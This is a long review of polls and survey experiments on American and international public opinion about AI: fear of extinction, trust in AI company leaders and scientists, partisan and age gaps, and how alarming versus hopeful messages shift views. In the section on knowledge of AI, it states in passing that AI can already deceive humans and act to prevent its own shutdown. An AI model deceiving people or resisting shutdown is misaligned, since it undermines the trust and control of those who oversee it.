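All these polls ask directly about the danger. When The Argument asked voters to name their two most important issues, only 6% chose AI. Jain reports that 25% of voters think extinction is likely but don't rank AI among their top issues. Since 27% think extinction is likely, that leaves about 2% of voters who also call AI a top issue. They make up roughly 7% of those who think AI will probably wipe out humanity, barely more than the 6% among all voters. Jain thinks this is because the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own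 lives. Some may also think that extinction is far off, or that no politician can prevent it. Many people who say extinction is likely don't seem to act on it as a firm belief, and a persuasive speaker might move them in either direction.

Extinction also ranks low among worries about AI itself. In YouGov's spring poll, 18% of respondents were very concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 63% about fake video and audio, 54% about lost privacy and 45% about lost jobs. YouGov asked about fifteen such harms, and each had at least twice as many very concerned respondents as extinction did.

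### Belief in the benefits, often by the same people

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against a race to build superintelligence, and in 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause. It surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read a description of "expert-level AI", which would work independently and match skilled people at a wide range of tasks, and then judged reasons for and against building it. Of the respondents, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to build it. When they then did the same for "superhuman AI", the survey's name for superintelligence, 66% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to build it.

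These groups must overlap. If 83% accept one statement and 66% accept another, at least 49% accept both, because the two shares add up to 149%. Those statements concern different kinds of AI, but views on superhuman AI alone also overlap. 67% thought solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to build it, so at least a third of Americans accepted both that reason and the extinction objection. The real overlap is probably much larger.

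However, someone can agree that extinction would be a good reason not to build a machine while thinking it will never happen. Between 61% and 66% of respondents accepted each of the six objections to superhuman AI, and about as many accepted the concentration of power in whoever builds it as accepted human extinction. They may have approved of any reason that sounded sensible. Some of the 23% who called extinction a bad reason not to build the technology may have meant that it was too improbable to count.

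The sponsor's interest could have affected the answers through the descriptions that respondents read. Respondents were told that many AI researchers believe superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that critics warn of extreme risks, and that supporters expect enormous benefits. The descriptions included both sides but made the technology sound close.

Pollsters without that cause find similarly mixed views. RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (2026) reports that 61% think AI has a strong capacity to alleviate suffering and open up new possibilities, including 65% of both Kamala Harris's and Donald Trump's supporters. The answers to these questions show that people find the promise attractive and, in general terms, believable, but none of the questions measures belief in Amodei's version of the abundance case, which includes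 a century of medical progress in a decade.

Many people will also say that AI's harms and benefits are equal when a poll offers that answer. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% said AI does more harm than good, 9% said more good than harm, and 52% said the two are equal. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer, and 53% chose more harm, 34% chose more good, and 13% had no opinion. If the two polls reached similar people, removing the middle answer added 14 points to "harm" and 25 points to "good", which suggests that people in the middle lean toward optimism. The comparison is rough because Quinnipiac asked about day-to-day life and Gallup asked about society.

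That difference probably matters, since people are gloomier about AI's effects on society than on their own lives. In YouGov's spring poll, 46% expected negative effects on society and 31% positive ones. For their own lives, 28% expected negative effects and 31% positive ones. People know their own lives at first hand but hear about society largely from others, so executives, campaigners and journalists could have most influence on what people expect for society.

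Public opinion has shifted toward worry about AI since 2020. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* (2026) asks people to choose between a statement about AI's potential to improve life and one about its risks. The share choosing the first fell from about 52% in 2020 to 43% in 2026, and the share choosing the second rose from about 33% to 49%. The risks listed in the second statement were job loss, loss of privacy and abuse of data, so people could choose it without thinking about extinction.

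### How fast people want AI to develop

Most Americans want AI to slow down, but far fewer want it to stop. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

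Support for a halt depends on what other options a survey offers. When Politico offered two choices, 48% said AI was already "good enough" and developers should pause, while 31% wanted them to continue because of the benefits. When Quinnipiac offered four, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The Future of Life Institute asked about each policy separately. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved safety, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many people backed both. Of the three surveys, only Quinnipiac's shows how many people prefer a halt to a slowdown.

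In a 2023 poll, YouGov tested whether it mattered who had called for a pause by randomly assigning respondents to three groups of about 330 people. In the group that read a plain question about a six-month pause, 57% supported it. Support was 61% in the group that first read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had asked for the pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 60% in the group that also read the critics' reply. Differences this small could easily be chance, so the leaders' endorsement and warning added little or nothing to support that was already high.

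### The public compared with people who build and study AI

The public and AI experts disagree more about AI's benefits than about almost anything else about AI. In August 2024, Pew Research Center found that 11% of American adults were more excited than concerned about AI. In a parallel survey of about 1,000 AI experts, most of whom had published or spoken at AI conferences, 47% were more excited. Pew also found that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026 about the next decade and also found that 17% expected a positive effect, while 42% expected a negative one.

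Experts know more about the technology, but many of them chose to work on it and earn their living from it. Their optimism could come from their knowledge, from their financial stake, or from optimists being more likely to enter the field, and a poll can't separate these explanations.

Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) found that in August 2026, Anthropic staff and a sample of American adults largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about the future. Of the staff who replied, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the American adults surveyed.

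YouGov's spring poll found the same reluctance to expect progress. It asked how AI compares with professionals now and how it would compare a decade later:

| Task | AI better than professionals now | AI better in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
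| Performing surgery | 14% | 21% |

Americans expected almost no change within ten years in research and software, the work that predictions of extinction and abundance both depend on. Both predictions assume that AI will soon far outdo people, so speakers on either side must first persuade this audience of that premise. People's views aren't consistent, though, since 54% in the same poll said that AI was already more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so.

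### Differences by party

Party differences on AI's dangers have reversed since 2023. In a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 70% of Trump's 2020 voters and 60% of Biden's thought AI was an existential threat. In Politico's September 2026 poll, 70% of Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The questions in the two polls were different, but YouGov's series shows a similar shift. Between 2023 and September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%.

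The gap between Democrats and Republicans seems to have opened late. A Clearer Thinking study of sixteen concerns about AI, using data from October 2025, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. By September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans thought AI's risks very serious. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was moving too fast. Trump may be part of the reason, because he dismisses warnings about extinction and people take cues from politicians they support. The pollsters didn't ask people where they got their opinions, so the polls can't confirm this.

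### Differences by age and by knowledge of AI

Young adults worry more than older people about extinction from AI. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. The younger group was also more worried about extinction in general, so only part of this gap is about AI. Young adults have since become more negative about AI in other ways. Gallup found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good in 2026, up from 27% in 2024. Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults was the first in which more than half of under-30s were more concerned than excited about AI (Tangermann, 2026, *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*).

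Yet young people are also more likely to be very optimistic about AI. In YouGov's spring poll, 17% of under-30s expected AI to have a very positive effect on their own lives, compared with 3% of people aged 65 and over. When asked which words described their feelings about AI, 22% of under-30s chose "excited" and 39% chose "concerned", compared with 5% and 53% of the oldest group. Older people are more uneasy about AI in general but less likely to think it will kill everyone.

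The evidence mostly suggests that people who are more familiar with AI are more worried about it. In 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them, although younger people probably used AI more, so age may explain some of the difference. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 79% of the people who scored highest on a test of what AI can do called extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. The high scorers were also more likely to see benefits: 91% called curing disease a good reason to build expert-level AI, compared with 68% of the low scorers.

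That test is a poor measure of knowledge, however. People scored a point for saying that AI can already deceive humans and another for saying that it can already act to prevent its own shutdown. Both answers are correct, but anyone who believed the warnings would have given them, so the test partly measured the fear it was supposed to explain. Support for unrestricted development was 46% among people who merely claimed advanced knowledge, 52% among those who work in AI and 39% among the lowest scorers. People who feel expert or work in the industry tend to be more confident in AI, while those who know about its worst behaviour tend to be more worried.

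All these groups overlap a great deal in how worried they are. In Clearer Thinking's statistical model, demographic characteristics explained only 8% of the variation in people's worry.

### Outside the United States

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about it. The share was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and was 16% in South Korea. Britain seems to have moved in the same direction as America since then. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in September 2026, after a week of public warnings. Repeated polls about extinction come overwhelmingly from the United States, so the levels of fear they measure are a poor guide to opinion in countries where people feel better about AI, hear from different speakers and have different reasons to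 trust them.

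## Surveys of who is trusted and what motives people see

People can trust a speaker on AI in at least three ways: to tell the truth about the technology, to build or use it responsibly, or to regulate it on everyone's behalf. Someone may believe an engineer's account of a model's dangers without wanting the engineer to decide whether to release it. The same person may want a government agency to make the rules while doubting most of what politicians say about AI. The persuasion experiments were about whether people trust speakers to tell the truth, but pollsters have asked more often about responsible conduct and regulation.

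### Trust in the people who run AI companies

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies. 74% had little or no trust in them (45% had none and 29% had not so much), while 21% had some and 3% had a lot. The question didn't specify what the leaders should be trusted to do, so it measures their general standing, and respondents may have been thinking of honesty, competence or wealth.

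A month earlier, the broadcaster CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab had asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine executives they trusted "to act responsibly on AI" (Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs*). A majority distrusted each of the nine. Distrust was highest for Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, at 81%. It was 79% for the investor Peter Thiel, 71% for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, 70% for Musk and 69% for Altman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had the lowest figure, 65%.

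Some of that distrust may be unfamiliarity. TechSpot gives Altman's trust rating as 31% and Nadella's as 35%, so trust and distrust add up to 100% for both men. The poll therefore seems to have had no "don't know" option, so people who had never heard of Nadella still had to choose. According to Gizmodo, the nine also included Amodei, who talks about catastrophe far more than Nadella does. Fewer young adults trusted Amodei than Nadella, so his warnings haven't made him stand out as responsible. They may still have helped him a little, since the poll can't show how he would have scored without them.

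Gallup also asks Americans how much they trust businesses to use AI responsibly, though most of these businesses don't build AI. In 2026, 27% trusted them "a lot" or "some", down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

However, AI companies are not unusually distrusted. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) subtracts the share of Americans who distrust each group to use AI responsibly from the share who trust it. AI companies scored −14, large technology companies −18, news organisations −22 and Hollywood −27. Only respondents themselves, their families and their friends scored above zero. News organisations carry most of the warnings and promises about AI to the public, so someone who distrusts Altman may well also distrust the newspaper that quotes him.

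### Whom people believe

In October 2025, the public relations firm Edelman surveyed about 1,000 people in each of five countries. Its report, *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), is the best measure of whom people trust to tell them the truth about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. It gives the share of respondents who trusted each kind of person.

| Who would tell the truth about generative AI | US | UK | Germany | Brazil | China |
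|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My friends and family | 71% | 71% | 60% | 69% | 88% |
| Someone like me | 68% | 68% | 62% | 78% | 87% |
| Scientists or AI researchers | 53% | 60% | 55% | 72% | 87% |
| The head of my own company (employees only) | 50% | 52% | 46% | 67% | 83% |
| Chief executives | 27% | 32% | 33% | 54% | 83% |
| Government leaders | 24% | 28% | 29% | 38% | not asked |

Respondents answered on a nine-point scale, and Edelman counted only the top four points as trust, so the 27% for American chief executives leaves out neutral respondents as well as distrustful ones. Twice as many Americans trusted researchers as trusted chief executives. Friends and family scored higher still, although most of them know little about AI, which suggests that people care more about honesty than expertise when deciding whom to trust on the subject. This may not hold for extinction warnings, because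 a friend can say from experience whether a chatbot helped with her tax return but has no experience of superintelligence.

An earlier survey suggests that working for a company makes an expert slightly less credible. Edelman (2024) asked people in 26 countries whom they trusted to tell them the truth about new technologies in general. On average, 74% trusted scientists, 66% trusted a company's technical experts and 51% trusted chief executives. If those figures hold for AI, a researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI should be more believable than the head of the company and slightly less believable than a professor. Representatives of non-governmental organisations scored 54%, barely above chief executives, so campaigners may not gain much credibility from having no product to sell.

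In a 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, Bryson Gillette asked people whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, so the answers reflect judgments of expertise as well as honesty. University AI researchers ranked first, followed by international bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five respondents trusted nobody. Those who knew least about what AI can do trusted company executives and engineers as much as university and non-profit researchers. The non-profit category includes researchers at groups like the Institute, but university researchers ranked higher, so the results don't simply favor the sponsor.

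### Whom people want in charge

When pollsters ask who should decide about AI, people usually choose independent experts over companies and governments. Anthropic (2026) commissioned a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. It found that 43% trusted independent experts to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Only 20% trusted the federal government, 20% international bodies and 15% AI companies, the lowest share for any institution in the survey. Anthropic is one of those companies and had no obvious reason to understate that figure.

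Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) reports a much higher figure for companies. In a survey of 2,036 Americans a few months earlier, 50% trusted technology companies to govern AI, compared with 56% for independent experts and 35% for the federal government. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since "technology companies" probably brings to mind familiar firms that make phones and search engines. Fathom's respondents also seem unusually positive about AI. They were slightly more likely to be excited than concerned, while Pew has found for years that concerned Americans far outnumber excited ones.

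Wording can also push the figure the other way. In an August 2023 poll that the advocacy group Public Citizen cites, 82% of voters didn't trust technology executives to regulate themselves. Asking about self-regulation reminds people of the conflict of interest, and some would object to any industry writing its own rules.

Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI but doubt that it will do it well. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that two-thirds thought government policy wouldn't ensure appropriate use, and Fortune reports that the public has little confidence in either party to manage AI. A person can want AI regulated and still expect the present government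 to do it badly.

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) describes a RAND survey that asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most popular single answer was "none of the above". Partnerships between countries or between government and business were the most popular of the remaining options. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some respondents may have chosen it because they thought nobody on the list deserved trust. The more important people thought it was to monitor powerful AI, the more they leaned toward a multinational partnership and away from private firms.

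The table puts the main American results for companies and their leaders side by side.

| Trust to do what | Whom the question was about | Share who trust them | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not specified | Leaders of AI companies | 24% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| Tell the truth | Chief executives, on generative AI | 27% | Edelman, October 2025 |
| Act responsibly | Altman, among adults aged 18 to 34 | 31% | CNBC and Generation Lab, August 2026, in TechSpot |
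| Act responsibly | Businesses that use AI | 27% | Gallup, 2026 |
| Regulate | AI companies | 15% | Anthropic, late 2025 |
| Regulate | Technology companies | 50% | Fathom, August–September 2025 |

Apart from Fathom's, the figures are all low and fairly close together. Many respondents may not be separating honesty from conduct and just be giving their overall feeling about rich technology executives. Readers still need the distinction to interpret the answers, because low trust in how an executive behaves doesn't reliably show whether people believe what he says.

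Trust differs a good deal between countries. Southeast Asians trust their own governments most to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The very high figures for China in Edelman's survey may partly reflect reluctance to criticise people in authority.

### How people see AI scientists

AI scientists have a worse reputation than other scientists, which could reduce any advantage their warnings and promises gain from people trusting researchers more than executives. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys to compare American views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents answered questions about climate science in November 2023 (1,538 people), and about AI and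 science in general in February 2024 (1,555) and February 2025 (1,716).

Respondents rated each field from 1 to 5 on 13 statements, which covered whether scientists are credible, prudent and unbiased, whether they correct their mistakes, and whether their work benefits people. The table gives the average score for six of the statements, and a higher score is always more favourable.

| Statement | AI, 2025 | Science in general, 2025 | Climate science, 2023 |
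|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists are competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| They are trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| They share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Their work avoids unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Their work benefits people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
| They take steps to prevent fraud | 3.11 | 3.17 | 3.19 |

Walter and colleagues attribute the poor view of AI scientists mainly to fear of unintended consequences. The survey item on that fear got AI's lowest score in both years and had the widest gap between AI and climate science (0.66 points). But their figures suggest that ordinary distrust matters about as much. Trustworthiness had almost the same gap with climate science (0.65) and the widest gap between AI and science in general (0.59). The gap in competence was much smaller (0.26). The public thinks AI scientists are competent but is less sure that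 they are honest or have the public's interests at heart.

The phrase "AI scientists" could mean professors or OpenAI employees, and the survey didn't separate them. People who pictured company staff may have rated them partly as businesspeople. That could explain why university researchers topped the Future of Life Institute's list even though AI scientists as a whole did poorly in this survey.

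Views of AI scientists were much less political than views of other scientists. Liberals rated all three fields more highly than conservatives did, but by 2025 the gap for AI was 0.28 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.85 for science in general and 1.32 for climate science in 2023. Political ideology accounted for about 2% of the variation in views of AI scientists and 31% for climate scientists. Dror Walter told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

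Those surveys ended well before the party gap in fear of AI became clear in 2026, so trust in AI scientists may since have split by party too. Trust in politicians to regulate AI is already split. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have, a 65-point gap that was the smallest of the eight.

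A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), supports the finding about unintended consequences. In it, 69.5% of respondents expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% expected valuable ones, so at least a fifth expected both.

Eom and colleagues also sorted people by how much authority they gave science, based on their trust in science as a source of knowledge, their willingness to defer to scientists and their confidence that science benefits society. Among those who gave it the most authority, 36.6% thought AI would be very beneficial for society, compared with 18.0% of those who gave it the least. Belief in serious risk differed little between the two groups, at 48.4% and 52.9% respectively. People therefore seem to need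 some trust in science to believe the promises about AI, but not to fear it. This could put optimists at a disadvantage with distrustful audiences. However, the comparison is partly circular, because someone who thinks that science benefits society will tend to think that AI does too.

### What motives people see

In May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults whether AI companies and developers were trying to encourage AI's use for each of four purposes. Respondents answered yes or no for each.

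| Purpose | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give themselves more power | 78% | 83% | 77% | 75% |
| Replace human workers with AI | 78% | 83% | 79% | 71% |
| Make scientific and medical advances | 71% | 70% | 68% | 79% |
| Make tasks easier for people | 68% | 65% | 62% | 76% |

Any two of these majorities add up to well over 100%, so they must overlap. At least 49% of adults, 53% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans must have said yes to both power and scientific advances. At least 27% of adults must have said yes to all three of power, replacing workers and scientific advances. The real overlaps are probably larger.

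About half the public or more thinks that AI companies have both good and bad motives. Both sides of the public argument tend to overlook this when they ask whether executives are sincere idealists or cynical salesmen. Someone with this view can believe that Amodei really wants to cure cancer and still suspect that he wants his company to control the cure. Proof of his sincerity would do little to reassure her, because she worries about how much power he would have.

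The poll is a limited measure of perceived motive. It didn't mention profit, probably the most obvious motive, and agreement bias may have raised all four figures. "Replace human workers" could also describe a result that respondents expect, whether or not companies are aiming for it. Most importantly for the dispute over extinction warnings, the question was about why companies promote AI. Someone who thinks they promote it to gain power may believe that their warnings serve the same purpose, or that the warnings are honest and the companies are pressing ahead anyway.

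People do mention profit when they speak freely. In April 2026 YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask 1,184 Americans what they would tell the leaders of the biggest AI companies. Of these, 32% raised corporate responsibility and trust, and 20% raised long-term dangers to humanity. One woman said she did not trust the companies "to make decisions not influenced by profits". All the participants had agreed to chat with an AI, so the sample doesn't represent the public and probably leaves out people who refuse to use AI.

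### Distrusting the leaders but sharing their fear

Many Americans distrust the heads of AI companies but share a fear that several of those leaders have voiced. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders and 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. At least 47% must therefore hold both views, which is nearly two-thirds of those who are concerned. These totals don't show whether distrustful people worry more than trusting people do.

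Other surveys suggest that people who worry more about AI are less trusting. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 30% of the people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact trusted nobody for guidance on safety, compared with about 20% of all respondents. Anthropic found that people who use AI every day both at work and at home trusted AI companies and every other institution more than the general public did, and worried less about every harm listed in the survey.

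Spoken answers about Elon Musk help explain why distrust and fear go together. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults answered open-ended questions aloud in March and April 2026. One question quoted Musk calling AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and more dangerous than nuclear warheads, and asked whether they trusted him to manage the risks. His warnings impressed many respondents, but most did not trust him to manage the risks. Several pointed out unprompted that he was warning about AI while building it. A sizeable minority thought his intelligence and record made him better suited than most.

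These respondents answered a question about managing risk, which covers both acting responsibly and having a say over the rules. A person can accept what Musk says about the danger and distrust him because of it, since building something he considers worse than nuclear weapons looks reckless. Each new warning he gives while continuing to build makes him look less responsible to that person. Others may see the contradiction as a sign that he doesn't believe his own warning. The recordings show that some people reason about the contradiction, but Slingshot Strategies doesn't report how many took each view, so it's unclear which conclusion is more common.

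Opinions of Musk also affected the answers. When Slingshot asked about his ownership of the chatbot Grok, people's replies depended more on how they already felt about him than on the product. Another question described Grok producing at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. If respondents heard that question before the one about risk, as the order of the published results suggests, it probably lowered their trust in him.

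The fear may also have come from sources other than company leaders. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, nearly half of Americans were concerned about extinction, a month before Altman and Hassabis signed their warning. Musk had been warning of it for years, but so had academics and science fiction writers. People who got the idea from a professor or a film can fear extinction and distrust every executive in the industry without contradicting themselves.

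Distrust could also cause some of the fear. Someone who thinks AI companies want power has a reason to fear what they would do with powerful AI, even if she rejects every step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. This fits Quinnipiac's finding that more people worried about humans using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own.

Distrust may even make some warnings more believable, depending on whether people expect executives to understate or exaggerate the dangers. When Edelman asked which was more likely, 70% of Americans said business leaders would not be fully honest with employees about job cuts from AI, and 30% said they would. Those 70% seem to expect leaders to hide bad news. If they expect the same about extinction, an executive's warning should persuade them more than a reassurance would, as with Walster's criminal. People who expect executives to exaggerate AI's power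 would draw the opposite conclusion. A pollster could find out which expectation is more common by asking whether AI executives usually make the dangers sound bigger or smaller than they believe them to be.

Slingshot's recordings also suggest that people respond to what a company gives up. One question included the information that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had then blacklisted it. Respondents of both parties praised the refusal, and some saw the blacklisting as proof that the company meant it. They learned about the blacklisting from the question, though, and most people hearing about Anthropic in ordinary life would not know about it. When Slingshot asked about AI companies without describing the dispute, most respondents said they didn't know enough to tell one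 company from another.

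## Experiments that compare alarming and hopeful messages

Unlike polls, survey experiments can show whether a warning or a promise changes anyone's mind. Researchers give different messages to randomly chosen groups, so any difference in the answers that is too large to be chance must come from the messages. Several such experiments on AI have been run since 2023. Some experiments vary the speaker, but the ones below varied only the message.

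### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Like Lennard, many critics say extinction warnings distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fake images and lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature*: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines about AI in the style of the New York Times to keep the style consistent across items. Participants read five items about catastrophe, five about present harms or five about benefits, while a control group read none. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to search the data afterwards for a favorable result.

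In February 2024, 3,000 Americans rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question mixed up how likely an outcome is with how much it would matter. In May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons how likely each outcome was within ten years and, separately, how great its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions. The table shows how much reading about catastrophe changed people's ratings. With 69 hypotheses, a few results would look convincing by chance, so the last column shows which ones remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

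| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change after reading about catastrophe | Survived the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
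| AI's capability to cause present harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| Impact of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, but the average rise was modest, at about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. The only result that supports the critics came in May, when people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points. The June experiment didn't reproduce this fall, although it was larger and asked everyone about every outcome instead of one picked at random. Its published figures imply that any real fall was probably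 no more than about a fifth of a point on the ten-point scale.

Even people who had just read about catastrophe thought present harms were more likely. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. Her cautious wording fits the evidence better than the article's title does. The experiments tested whether reading about extinction makes people stop worrying about bias or jobs, and found no consistent sign that it does. But some critics are making a different claim, that extinction warnings take up news coverage, research money and politicians' time. A minister could worry equally about both dangers but have time for a summit on only one. Testing this claim would require studying newspapers, budgets and parliaments.

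Participants also thought that a catastrophe, if it came, would have about the same impact as present harms or benefits. Few people can believe that human extinction would have no more impact than biased software, so many participants were probably picturing something less severe. The main article plots the June ratings of all four groups, including people who read about benefits, but gives exact effects only for the catastrophe headlines.

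### A frightening and a hopeful version of the same warning

For her master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger ran an experiment with 1,200 Americans on how the tone of an AI warning affects readers. She wrote three articles, each saying that AI could lead to catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. One focused on the danger, one on promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope. A control group read nothing. The hopeful articles offered hope of avoiding disaster, so she didn't test the promises of abundance that Andreessen and Amodei make.

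The frightening article raised perceived risk most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of the frightening article's readers rated the risk of an existential catastrophe 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The share of its readers who rated the risk 1 was a third of the control group's.

Readers found the frightening article less credible than the others, and people who found an article less credible saw less risk, which partly offset the effect of fear. This resembles Wood's finding that readers thought an interviewee less objective when he took an extreme position. However, Roniger measured credibility without varying it, so some readers may have doubted the frightening article because they already thought AI was harmless.

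All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. Roniger's figures therefore don't establish the claim, in a summary posted beneath her account, that hope creates greater support for regulation. People who felt more afraid were also more likely to support regulation. The hopeful article seems to have raised support because readers found it credible and came away more confident that regulation would work.

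The frightening article did the most to raise support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Fear increased support for a pause and hope reduced it, perhaps because hopeful readers thought somebody was already dealing with the problem. In YouGov's 2023 test, by contrast, a sentence about "profound risks" added little or nothing to support for a pause, so a whole article may be more persuasive than a single sentence.

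Roniger advises caution about her results because she tested many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so differences between the articles other than tone could have affected the answers.

### Good news and bad news about AI

A survey experiment in May 2024 came closer to comparing optimists' messages with those of their critics. Researchers gave some Americans a mock news article about AI's benefits, others an article of similar length about its risks, and a control group only a short definition of AI. Both articles covered the same subjects, including jobs, health care, public safety and education. The analysis included about 3,000 people, who rated each item from 1 to 7.

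| What people rated | Change after good news | Change after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| How positive AI's effects on daily life will be | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Whether the benefits outweigh the risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| How important federal regulation is | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Whether scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No clear change | +0.31 |

Bad news shifted people's views two to three times as much as good news, as Slovic's asymmetry principle predicts. The researchers tested only one article of each kind, so the bad-news article may just have been stronger. It also dealt with errors, surveillance and unfeeling robots, so the result doesn't show that an extinction warning would have as large an effect. An earlier experiment mentioned extinction in only one sentence, which said that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI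 was 55% among people who read it, 58% among those who read no message and 59% among those who read a hopeful sentence.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave participants much more to read. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found little effect. To check that one session of reading could change opinions at all, they also gave some Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other large harms. They compared 97 readers' answers before and after reading the packet.

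The study measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which show how many times better the answers fit a real change than no change. Readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, and lost confidence in safety testing, with a factor of about 37. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers stayed much the same. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they changed their views about whether people might lose control of AI, the question closest to human extinction.

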